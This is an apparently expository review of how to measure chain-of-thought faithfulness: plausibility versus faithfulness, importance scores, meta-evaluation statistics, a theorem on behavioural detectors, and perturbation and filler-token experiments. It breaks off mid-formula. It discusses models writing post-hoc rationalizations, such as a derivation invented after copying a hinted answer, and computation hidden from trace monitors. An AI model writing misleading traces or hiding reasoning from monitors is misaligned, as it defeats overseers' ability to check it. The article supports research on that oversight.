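# Measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness: proxy metrics and ground-truth labels

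## Faithfulness, plausibility and importance are different properties

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before giving its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" that lead to the final answer. In that paper's experiments, models wrote a chain of thought after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Newer "reasoning models" write one by default, and on a hard competition problem the text, also called a trace, can run to hundreds of steps.

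Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and many people read the steps to decide whether to trust it. A doctor can check the steps leading to a suggested diagnosis, and a safety team can search traces for signs of cheating. The 2022 paper described the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, and added in brackets that a full account of the underlying computations remained an open question.

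The idea that chain of thought is a window into the model has spread more widely than the caveat that came with it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 by how heavily they relied on the traces. By this count, 21.7% of the papers had a method or safety argument that would fail if the traces did not reflect the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. GPT-4o worked from excerpts, so the overall percentage is rough.

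Whether that reliance is justified depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately the trace describes the process that produced the answer. That process involves billions of numerical operations for every word, so nobody can read it directly. Researchers choose among several related properties to measure instead.

### Convincing text and accurate text

Researchers used the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" before chain-of-thought prompting existed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discussed explanations of language-processing models in general, such as heat maps that highlight the words a classifier supposedly relied on. They complained that researchers kept conflating plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", with faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In their example,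 a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, so readers' ratings measure plausibility. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

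The reader of a trace is often an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to rate another model's trace. Like a human reader, the judge has access only to the text, so a trace counts as plausible if it convinces either kind of reader.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, extended the two terms to the explanations that large language models give of themselves. They argued that training on human feedback and the demand for user-friendly interfaces both push models towards explanations that people find convincing, possibly making them less faithful. This argument from incentives doesn't establish how much faithfulness is lost. A trace can easily be both faithful and plausible, or neither, so the trade-off that the "versus" in their title suggests need not exist in any given case.

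### One sum, five cases

Suppose that a model, asked for 17 + 28, writes this:

> 7 + 8 = 15. Write 5, carry 1.
> 1 + 2 = 3, and the carried 1 makes 4.
> The answer is 45.

Suppose also that an observer knows exactly what the model computed, which almost never happens in practice. In the simplest case, the model added the units, kept the carry and used it when adding the tens. The trace describes this process, so it is faithful, and it is also plausible to anyone who can add.

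Now an experimenter deletes the first line and lets the model continue from what is left. The model adds 7 and 8 again without writing it down, and still answers 45. Importance means how much the answer changes when someone removes or alters a step, so this line had none. It was still faithful, because the model did carry the 1 in the original run and the line recorded it.

In another version, the prompt contains the stray note "Answer key: 45". The model takes 45 from the note and writes a derivation that ends at 45. Its three lines are identical to those in the plain version, so no reader could tell the two traces apart. The model then copies its final answer from the digits of the derivation. If the experimenter changes the 4 in the second line to a 5, the model answers 55. The derivation is therefore highly important to the final answer, but it is a false account of where 45 came from.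 If the note had contained 46, the derivation would have ended at 46. Researchers use the term post-hoc rationalization for reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer already settled by other means.

The model might instead make an arithmetic error. Suppose it writes "7 + 8 = 16. Write 6, carry 1" and answers 46, and it did compute 16 and use it to get the answer. Correcting the 16 to 15 changes the answer to 45. Any reader will distrust this trace, but it is faithful and very useful to an engineer looking for the bug.

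The last case involves verbalization, which is the trace's explicit mention of a factor that influenced the answer. The note is present again, and the model writes, "The note gives 45. Checking: 7 + 8 = 15, carry 1, so 45 is right." The trace mentions the note accurately, but the model never did the check, and deleting the check from the trace changes nothing.

| What happened | Faithful | Plausible | Derivation important | Real source of the answer mentioned | Answer correct |
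|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model carried the 1 and needed the written line | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The model carried the 1, and repeats the carry silently without the line | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The answer came from the note; the final line copies an invented derivation | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The model really took 7 + 8 to be 16 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| The trace mentions the note, then adds a check that never took place | in part | yes | no | yes | yes |

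Evaluators can reasonably label an explanation partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought no explanation would meet a strict yes-or-no standard, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They called for grading faithfulness by degree instead.

The assumption that the model carried the 1 may be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) summarises the findings on how the model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Because that explanation came after the answer, it is not a chain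 of thought in the strict sense. A model that writes a carry before it answers can at least use the written digits as it continues.

The same summary contains closer parallels. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its trace described taking the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found internal signs of that step. For the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of the calculation that the trace reported. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there, much as in the case of the note. Anthropic adds that its method captures only a fraction of the total computation even on short prompts, so the model may have done the cosine calculation without the method detecting it.

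### How importance differs from necessity, and from faithfulness

Deleting a line is only one way to put a number on importance. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, leave the trace as it is and resample. They stop it at some point *s*, let the model finish 50 times, and record the share of completions that reach the original answer. Call that share V(*s*). They do the same with the next step *a* included, which gives Q(*s*, *a*). The importance of the step is the difference, a quantity known in reinforcement learning as the advantage:

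A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

For the sum, a competent model might reach 45 in all 50 completions that start before the carry line and in all 50 that start after it. The line's advantage is then zero, even though column addition requires the carry. Du and colleagues make this point with logical expressions, where a step can be logically necessary and still score zero because the model would have produced an equivalent step anyway. They regard the zero as informative because the step doesn't help an observer predict the answer. But "importance" then depends on the method, since replacing the carry with a wrong digit might well lead the model to a wrong answer even when the line has zero advantage.

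Their most striking example comes from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look similar, but the first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

People are bad at spotting such differences. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 participants traces for simple maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change a given later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The test concerned effects on a later sentence rather than on the final answer, but it does show that readers mostly can't tell which sentences are important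 within a trace.

Although this section has so far treated importance and faithfulness as separate, some researchers build importance into the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a faithful trace. One is causal relevance, which rules out any statement that could be replaced with its negation without changing the answer. The carry line that the model can silently recompute would fail this condition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the information behind the answer travel from the prompt through the trace, without shortcuts such as silent recomputation.

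*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) goes further and treats the necessity of steps as faithfulness. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of 100 texts and was instructed to explain why each step was necessary. With this instruction, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the necessity score rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The paper concludes that "Faithfulness cannot be prompted into existence." By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, however, the experiment measured importance, and it is still unknown how accurately the model described its own process under either prompt.

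The stricter definition, which requires a faithful step to be important as well as accurate, is useful for monitoring. Somebody who monitors a model wants the reasoning to pass through the text, so that nothing decisive can happen out of sight. A true line that the model can do without doesn't give that assurance. But the stricter definition also makes faithfulness depend on how hard the problems are. Du and colleagues found that traces contained influential steps less often on easier problem sets, such as the grade-school collection GSM8K, than on competition problems. A model that writes perfectly accurate arithmetic would therefore count as less faithful as its problems get easier, even though its descriptions are just as accurate. It seems better to report faithfulness and importance separately. A low importance score is then still a reason to doubt how much the trace can reveal, but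 it doesn't count as proof that the trace is false.

### Correctness, verbalization and monitorability

The slip with 7 + 8 raises the question of whether a faithful trace has to be correct. In a 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues said it does, defining a faithful explanation as both procedurally correct and accurate about the model's decision process. The 2026 version relaxes this because the model can itself reason incorrectly, although sound reasoning is still one of the four conditions. The relaxed position is more sensible, since a definition that requires correct steps would exclude accurate reports of mistakes, which are among the reports an overseer most needs.

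*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often faithfulness and answer correctness diverge. Two experts read more than 1,000 traces from four models and judged whether each was faithful. They labeled 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers as unfaithful (23%) and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers as faithful (48%). Because the experts relied on reading the traces, some of the association between wrong answers and unfaithful traces may only reflect experts mistaking bad reasoning for unfaithful reasoning.

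Verbalization is easier to check than faithfulness because it requires only a known influence and a search of the trace for a mention of it. If the note produced the answer and the trace leaves it out, the trace has omitted something that mattered, but even when the trace mentions the note, the rest may still be invented, like the check that never took place. Barez and colleagues likewise treat a low verbalization rate as evidence of unfaithful traces, but say a high rate does not guarantee that the other steps contributed to the answer or that every important factor appears.

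Monitorability is how well a reader can use a trace to predict or detect a specified property of the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on held-out cases. Monitorability has no column in the table because it depends on the reader. It also depends on the property being monitored. A monitor reading the invented derivation of 45 could predict that the answer will be 45, but could not detect that the model had used the note.

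*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise distinguishes its measure from faithfulness. One property it measures is legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. A trace in garbled shorthand could accurately record the model's reasoning and still be useless to a human monitor.

Li and colleagues show that a monitor can fail because of its own limitations. They asked a jury of three language models to label another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the analysis, the model's final answer and the reference answer. For one of the models under review, the jury chose the right label in 42% of cases, while always choosing "correct" would have been right in 53%. Because the jury had the reference answer, its task did not depend on whether the analysis was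 faithful, so its failure is not evidence that the analysis was unfaithful.

### One trace or many, proxy or label

A statement about faithfulness can concern one trace or many. In Shen and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.6% of a set of algebra problems correctly, and experts judged 26.0% of its traces unfaithful. LLaMA3.1-8B solved 75.3% correctly, with 22.0% of its traces judged unfaithful. Averages like these may help someone choose between models, but someone looking at one answer learns only that about a quarter of such traces are unfaithful. Many faithfulness experiments produce evidence about averages, and a metric that estimates an average well can still be poor at identifying the unfaithful traces.

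Most available scores are proxy metrics, which measure an observable property in place of faithfulness, such as the share of answers that change after a deletion or an LLM judge's rating. To learn whether a proxy works, researchers need a meta-evaluation, which tests the metric against ground-truth labels and is only as reliable as those labels.

A ground-truth label is based on knowledge of how the answer was produced, independent of the metric being tested. Suppose the prompt shows 17 plus a smudge, and the note gives 45. The model cannot have found 45 by adding, so a trace that presents the carry as the source of the answer is unfaithful, however good it looks. A human label is an annotator's judgment after reading the trace. Shen and colleagues call their human labels ground truth, but they openly explain that the internal reasoning path is unobservable, so their annotators looked for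 visible signs such as skipped steps or a selective explanation. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this is a careful measurement of plausibility. The same annotators would have had no visible reason to object to the invented derivation of 45.

### Three statistics for comparing scores with labels

Meta-evaluations report their results in a few standard numbers.

AUROC is the chance that a metric ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspect than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. For example, a metric might give three unfaithful traces suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four faithful ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The trace at 0.9 outranks all four faithful traces, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.4 outranks two. The metric therefore orders 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.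 An AUROC below 0.5 means the metric tends to rank faithful traces as more suspect than unfaithful ones. Flipping the sign of every score in the example would give an AUROC of 0.25.

Diagnosticity is a similar measure for tests that supply pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. It is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the faithful explanation higher.

AUROC needs no cut-off between "suspect" and "fine". Someone who has to act on individual traces does need one, and F1 describes how well the resulting flags work. Take 100 traces, 20 of them unfaithful, and a metric that flags 25, of which 15 really are unfaithful. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of unfaithful traces that it catches, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

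F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

F1 depends heavily on how common unfaithful traces are, so it is hard to interpret without the base rate. A metric that flags every trace has an F1 of 0.33 on this set. On a set with 60 unfaithful traces in 100, the same metric has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75, higher than the working metric's score above.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two annotators each call 20 traces of 100 unfaithful, and 12 of those are the same traces. They then also agree on 72 faithful ones, which makes 84% agreement. But two people who each handed out 20 "unfaithful" labels at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of traces. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement over that:

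κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

In the security study by Li and colleagues, two human labellers of the same analyses reached a kappa of 0.56, while the jury of language models reached only about 0.15 with either of them. Shen and colleagues report agreement of 81.0 to 97.2 on a scale of 100, but they measured it after their annotators had discussed the disputed cases and discarded those they could not resolve. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, so two annotators who both accept every invented derivation of 45 would be in full agreement on those traces even though they are wrong.

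## What theory says about measuring faithfulness from behaviour

Many tests of faithfulness examine only a model's inputs and outputs. An experimenter changes the question or the trace and infers from the new answer whether the original trace was accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that all such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is how well a model's outputs under different conditions fit together.

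### Self-consistency

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process inside the model, but these tests only compare the model's outputs with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model could produce its answer and its explanation by separate routes, perhaps with no shared parameters, and the two could still match in every test. They compare the tester to a police officer questioning a suspect whose story has stayed consistent for hours. The suspect may be telling the truth, or the officer may not have asked the right question yet. A test result that labels a single explanation faithful is therefore provisional, since a later test could still reveal an inconsistency.

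A test that looked inside the model would be more like a lie detector, which measures blood pressure and sweating. Lie detectors are notoriously unreliable, and tests of a model's internals may be too. The LessWrong post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that scores for explanations of how a model performs a task internally are highly sensitive to the experimental set-up.

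Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Even "necessary" seems too strong for some of the tests. In the 17 + 28 example, the model silently redid the carry that had been deleted from its trace and gave the same answer. A test that requires the answer to change would fail that model, although the trace was accurate.

They also ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, along with their own measure, CC-SHAP, which they likewise classify as a measure of self-consistency. In one of the tasks, e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-2's chains of thought scored 100% faithful on two tests and 0% on three. GPT-2 is a weak model that kept its answer almost whatever the experimenters did, so it always passed the tests that require a stable answer and always failed those that require a changed one. Scores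 for a stronger model, LLaMA 2-7b, ranged from 1% to 65% on the same task.

The tests disagree too much for all of them to be measuring the same thing accurately. One of them could still be measuring faithfulness, since a correct test would also disagree with faulty ones. The case against behavioural tests depends mainly on the conceptual argument, which Parcalabescu and Frank stated only informally.

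### The indistinguishability theorem

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) state a formal version in *SIFT*. The theorem takes up only a few lines of the October 2026 preprint, which is mostly a stress test of faithfulness detectors. They call a mechanism faithful if the computation described in the trace causally produces the answer. In an "epiphenomenal" mechanism, the model writes the trace, but the answer comes from somewhere else.

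An intervention is a change to the question or the trace, such as deleting a step. Fix a set *I* of interventions, apply each one to a question *x* and trace *c*, let the model *M* answer, and record the results:

R(*M*, *x*, *c*) = {(*i*, *M*(*i*(*x*, *c*))) : *i* in *I*}

This list is the model's response profile. A behavioural detector is any rule *g* that turns a profile into a score between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, if a faithful mechanism M_f and an idle one M_u have the same profile, every behavioural detector gives them the same score. To prove it, call the shared profile *p* and substitute:

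D(M_f) = *g*(*p*) = D(M_u)

Any cut-off on the score then gives both mechanisms the same verdict.

The theorem assumes that the detector receives only the profile and that the two profiles are exactly identical. If a model samples its answers at random, the probabilities must match, because otherwise enough repetitions would reveal a difference. The theorem holds for any *g*, so a larger detector or more training data would not help. It does not show that such a pair exists in any real model.

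Suppose two models are asked for 17 + 28 and write out the same column addition. The first, the adder, works through the sum column by column and writes down each step. It checks each written line against the question before relying on it, and redoes any line that is missing or wrong. The second, the recaller, has memorised a table of two-digit sums. It looks up 45, prints the column addition from a template, and ignores the printed text when it answers.

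| Intervention | Adder's answer | Recaller's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| Delete the line with the carry | 45 | 45 |
| Put that line in other words | 45 | 45 |
| Change "carry 1" to "carry 2" | 45 | 45 |
| Change the question to 17 + 29 | 46 | 46 |

The adder's trace leaves out the checking but otherwise describes where 45 came from, while the recaller's trace describes steps that didn't produce its answer. Reading the traces doesn't help either, since they are identical. An experimenter who could change the models' internal states could tell them apart. Overwriting the adder's stored carry with 0, after the check, would make it answer 35, but the recaller has no stored carry that feeds into its answer.

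### How often do real mechanisms look alike?

The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of a behavioural detector, because a function returns the same output for the same input. The same proof covers detectors that use the model's internal states. Mohammad and colleagues propose one that condenses those states into a few families of quantities, and it would give the same score to any two mechanisms that matched on all of them. The practical question for any detector is how often a faithful and an unfaithful mechanism produce the same record.

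That frequency limits how well any behavioural detector can perform. Suppose we pair every faithful trace with every unfaithful one, and let *q* be the fraction of pairs in which the two response profiles are identical. Each of these pairs is a tie and counts as half in the AUROC, so no behavioural detector can have an AUROC above 1 − *q*/2. The maximum is 0.9 when *q* is 0.2, which would still be an excellent detector, but it falls to 0.6 when *q* is 0.8.

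Mohammad and colleagues concede that a better choice of interventions can lower *q*. If the adder trusted its written lines instead of checking them, changing "carry 1" to "carry 2" would make it answer 55 and so separate it from the recaller, which deleting or rewording the line would not do. In a real experiment on models that may abstain from acting, *Why2Speak* (2026) found that raw counts of changed answers greatly overstated how much the models depended on their reasoning, because disrupting the format was enough to change what they did. When the experimenters compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text, the remaining effect of the content was modest but statistically reliable.

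Task difficulty also matters. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If a model cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps, it has no counterpart that does the multiplication silently and writes steps it didn't use. On easier tasks, text that doesn't contribute to the answer seems to be common. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model internally settled on an answer with when the trace reached it, across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. These points often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled on its answer.

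The most direct evidence comes from applying an external and an internal intervention to the same items. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B chains of lookups among made-up words and told it to state each intermediate word. They replaced one stated word with another and let the model continue. In 88.2% of cases, the answer changed to the one the new word implied. Then they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that word with activations from a run in which the other word was correct (activation patching). The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases.

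Only the text edit worked in 111 of roughly 850 matched cases, and only the patch worked in 14. A test that only edits text can't distinguish those 111 cases from the ones in which both worked. The gap was widest on the easiest items, at 20.2 percentage points for two lookups compared with 6.6 for six. Limitations of patching may explain part of the gap. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit of the method, the answer changed in only 83% of cases. They also tested just two small models from one family on artificial lookups, and both interventions measure importance, not the accuracy of the trace as a whole. The result roughly indicates how often the two kinds of evidence disagree in one setting, but it isn't an estimate of *q*.

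Even so, the possibility of look-alikes should limit what people conclude from a single test. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change and still gave almost the same final answer as before. The paper takes this to confirm that the trace was a post-hoc justification. But a model that used its reasoning, noticed the false premise and corrected it would have responded the same way, like the adder with its altered carry. The theorem doesn't undermine the milder conclusion in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that a trace is weak evidence about the computation if edits rarely change the answer, and is more plausibly connected to it if targeted edits reliably do.

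### The disagreement problem

Researchers had faced a similar problem with feature attributions, which score each input's influence on a prediction, such as how much an applicant's income counted towards a refused loan. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* examined how often attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. The median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5, according to a summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

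Faithfulness metrics also disagree about which explanation method to believe. Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that different metrics gave the best scores to different explanations. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested three metrics on a linear model, where the correct explanation is known because each input's contribution is its value times a learned coefficient. They scrambled a growing share of the correct explanations, which should make a sound metric's score steadily worse. This happened only for the metric that perturbs inputs in order of their supposed importance and tracks the loss of accuracy. Another metric's score barely changed until half the explanations were scrambled, and the third's did not move consistently in either direction.

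For neural networks trained on real data, Barr and colleagues knew in advance only that random explanations should rank last, so they could report that the metrics disagreed but not which one was right.

The problem persists with explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics to explanations from four language models. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average. One of the two must be wrong each time they conflict, so their error rates add up to at least 48%, and at least one metric is wrong in at least 24% of cases. These figures are only lower bounds, because both metrics can be wrong when they agree.

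That calculation holds only if both metrics are meant to measure the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that attribution metrics mostly are not. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative if it contains either "awful" or "boring". A review contains both words, and an explanation highlights "awful". The verdict stays negative when only that word is kept, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. The verdict also stays negative when the word is deleted, so the explanation fails a test of necessity. Both results are correct, and they conflict because the highlight doesn't specify whether the word is meant to be sufficient for the verdict or necessary for it.

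Shanklin and colleagues argue that checking whether metrics converge is useful only after researchers have decided what the explanation means. Their argument covers highlights and attributions. A written trace usually has a more definite meaning than a highlight, but it can still be ambiguous. For example, the line "Carry 1" may mean only that the model carried the 1, or also that the answer depended on that line.

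### Circular validation

A new metric justified by its agreement with established ones inherits their errors. This justification is tempting when no labels are available, and *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) cautiously proposes agreement between attribution methods as a proxy for faithfulness. Suppose an existing metric classifies 70 of 100 traces correctly, and a new one agrees with it on 90. The new metric then classifies between 60 and 80 correctly. A perfect metric would agree with the old one on only 70 traces, so a researcher who selected metrics by agreement would choose the new metric over the perfect one.

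One metric that Barr and colleagues tested scores each set of explanations only by its average distance from all the others, with the closest set ranked best. They note that if most of the sets are poor, the top-ranked one will probably be poor too.

Metrics can also agree because they share a method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics which alter an image pixel by pixel tend to rank explanations similarly, and warned that selecting only similar metrics can bias the result. Three tests that all delete sentences from a trace would have the same trouble when a model silently recomputes the deleted content, so their agreement would be little more evidence than the result of one test.

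Low agreement with older metrics doesn't show that a new metric is valid either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.10 to 0.30 between its new metric and older ones, and interprets them as a sign that the metric captures something complementary, but noise would also correlate weakly with the older metrics. The paper had no ground truth, so it presents the comparison as a sanity check and not as proof of superiority. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) also states that it measures how far proxies agree and does not verify them.

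Some validations are only partly circular. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* checks whether its metrics reproduce an ordering based on verbalization labels, which the metrics never use. This is better than comparing one answer-change score with another, but verbalization is still a proxy for faithfulness.

### What an independent label must supply

Ground-truth labels avoid the circularity because they rest on independent knowledge of how the answer was produced. Mohammad and colleagues mention getting labels by construction, such as planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out, or by expert audit. To tell the adder from the recaller, an expert needs to know more than the traces show, for example that the recaller was built around a table of sums. Researchers can get close to this kind of knowledge by editing a model so that its answers come from a known source. They still have to confirm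 that the cue or the edit determined the answer in the case they label.

The knowledge also has to be about the model itself. In some of the attribution studies described in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), researchers generate data from a rule they wrote and use that rule as the standard. But a network trained on that data may learn a different rule that gives mostly the same predictions. Barr and colleagues avoided this problem by using the trained linear model's coefficients as the standard.

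Finally, the unfaithful examples have to be hard to spot. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes how Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity using random explanations as the unfaithful ones. A metric that scores random highlights as unfaithful may still score a fluent, invented derivation of 45 as faithful. Pairs like the adder and the recaller, which have the same text and responses but are known to differ in origin, would be a much harder test. A purely behavioural metric can't exceed an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs, so any metric that did would have to use information from outside the response profile.

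## Experiments that edit the reasoning text

Many current behavioural tests derive from four experiments by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In each one, the experimenters changed a model's reasoning trace and then asked the model for its answer again. The model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, and the questions came from eight multiple-choice sets on subjects like school science, algebra and logic. Its traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

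### The four tests of 2023

| Test | What changes | What the experimenter records | Outcome read as a good sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The trace stops after no sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on | How often the answer matches the one given after the full trace | Few matches |
| Adding mistakes | One sentence now contains an error, and the model writes the rest again | How often the answer matches the original one | Few matches |
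| Paraphrasing | A language model rewords the opening sentences, and the original model writes the rest | Accuracy | No loss |
| Filler tokens | Rows of dots replace the whole trace | Accuracy | No gain over answering with no trace |

The early answering test checks for post-hoc rationalization by cutting the reasoning trace short and asking the model for its answer. For 17 + 28, the experimenter would ask with no trace, then after the line with the carry, then after the next line. If the model answers 45 every time, it may have settled on 45 before it wrote anything. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched the full-trace answer against the share of the trace shown, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means that cutting the trace short never changed the answer. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 on the easier part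 of ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions.

A question set could score highly even when the traces barely improved accuracy. On the logic set LogiQA, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the set's score of 0.26 was the second highest.

The low scores on easy sets were partly unavoidable. On the easier ARC questions, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace. Two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so the trace could have changed the answer on at most about 8% of these questions, however the model used it.

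Lanham and colleagues had a language model rewrite one sentence of the trace to include an error. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. The rewritten sentence replaced 24% with 20%. The model continued from that sentence, calculated 6%, and picked a wrong option. A changed answer like this counts as a sign that the model uses its trace. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 and ranked the question sets in almost the same order as early answering did.

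Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a trace carries information that a human reader would miss. In one experiment, the paraphrasing model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, so it could not help answer it. The last sentences were left out because they almost always state the answer, and the original model could have copied it from there. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a hidden code. But a model that ignored its trace would also pass this test, so a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness.

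The filler test replaces the trace with dots to check whether a trace helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute with. If the dots raised accuracy, the model could be doing useful computation that its written traces leave out. Lanham and colleagues found no gain on any dataset, and accuracy fell slightly on some.

The researchers designed each test to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful. They didn't present any of the tests as conclusive, and they couldn't say how much weight each result deserved without knowing the model's real reasoning.

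### Filler tokens since 2023

Newer models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauner, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models on questions that they had to answer without written reasoning. On small systems of equations, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%.

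Brauner and colleagues also copied DeepSeek V3's stored internal state at the dots from one equation problem into another. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in about 6% it became the answer to the first problem. The model was therefore using information stored at the dots that a reader could not see.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found that filler improved results by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. Qwen3-235B improved with all 17 kinds of filler when it counted variables in computer code, but with none of them on multi-step arithmetic. In one multiplication experiment, the gain remained after the researchers stopped the filler positions from drawing on the question. The model can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so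 the researchers don't attribute the gain to extra computation alone.

The 2023 result on filler therefore describes one older model. Newer results show that some models can do useful work without writing it down, but they don't measure how often an ordinary trace leaves such work out.

Some later papers use the name "filler tokens" for a different test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the trace, whereas Lanham and colleagues tested whether filler tokens improved accuracy. A model that can add 17 and 28 unaided would fail the newer test because its answer would stay the same, but it would pass the older one because filler tokens would not make it more accurate.

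### Scores that track accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a reasoning trace, which takes less compute to measure. They took a high share as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models write less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

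Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They found a similar trend in some of them, but also a flaw in the score. Weak models often favour particular letters, and a model that always picks A will give the same answer with and without a trace for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing one share by another:

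Normalized unfaithfulness = *U* / *N*

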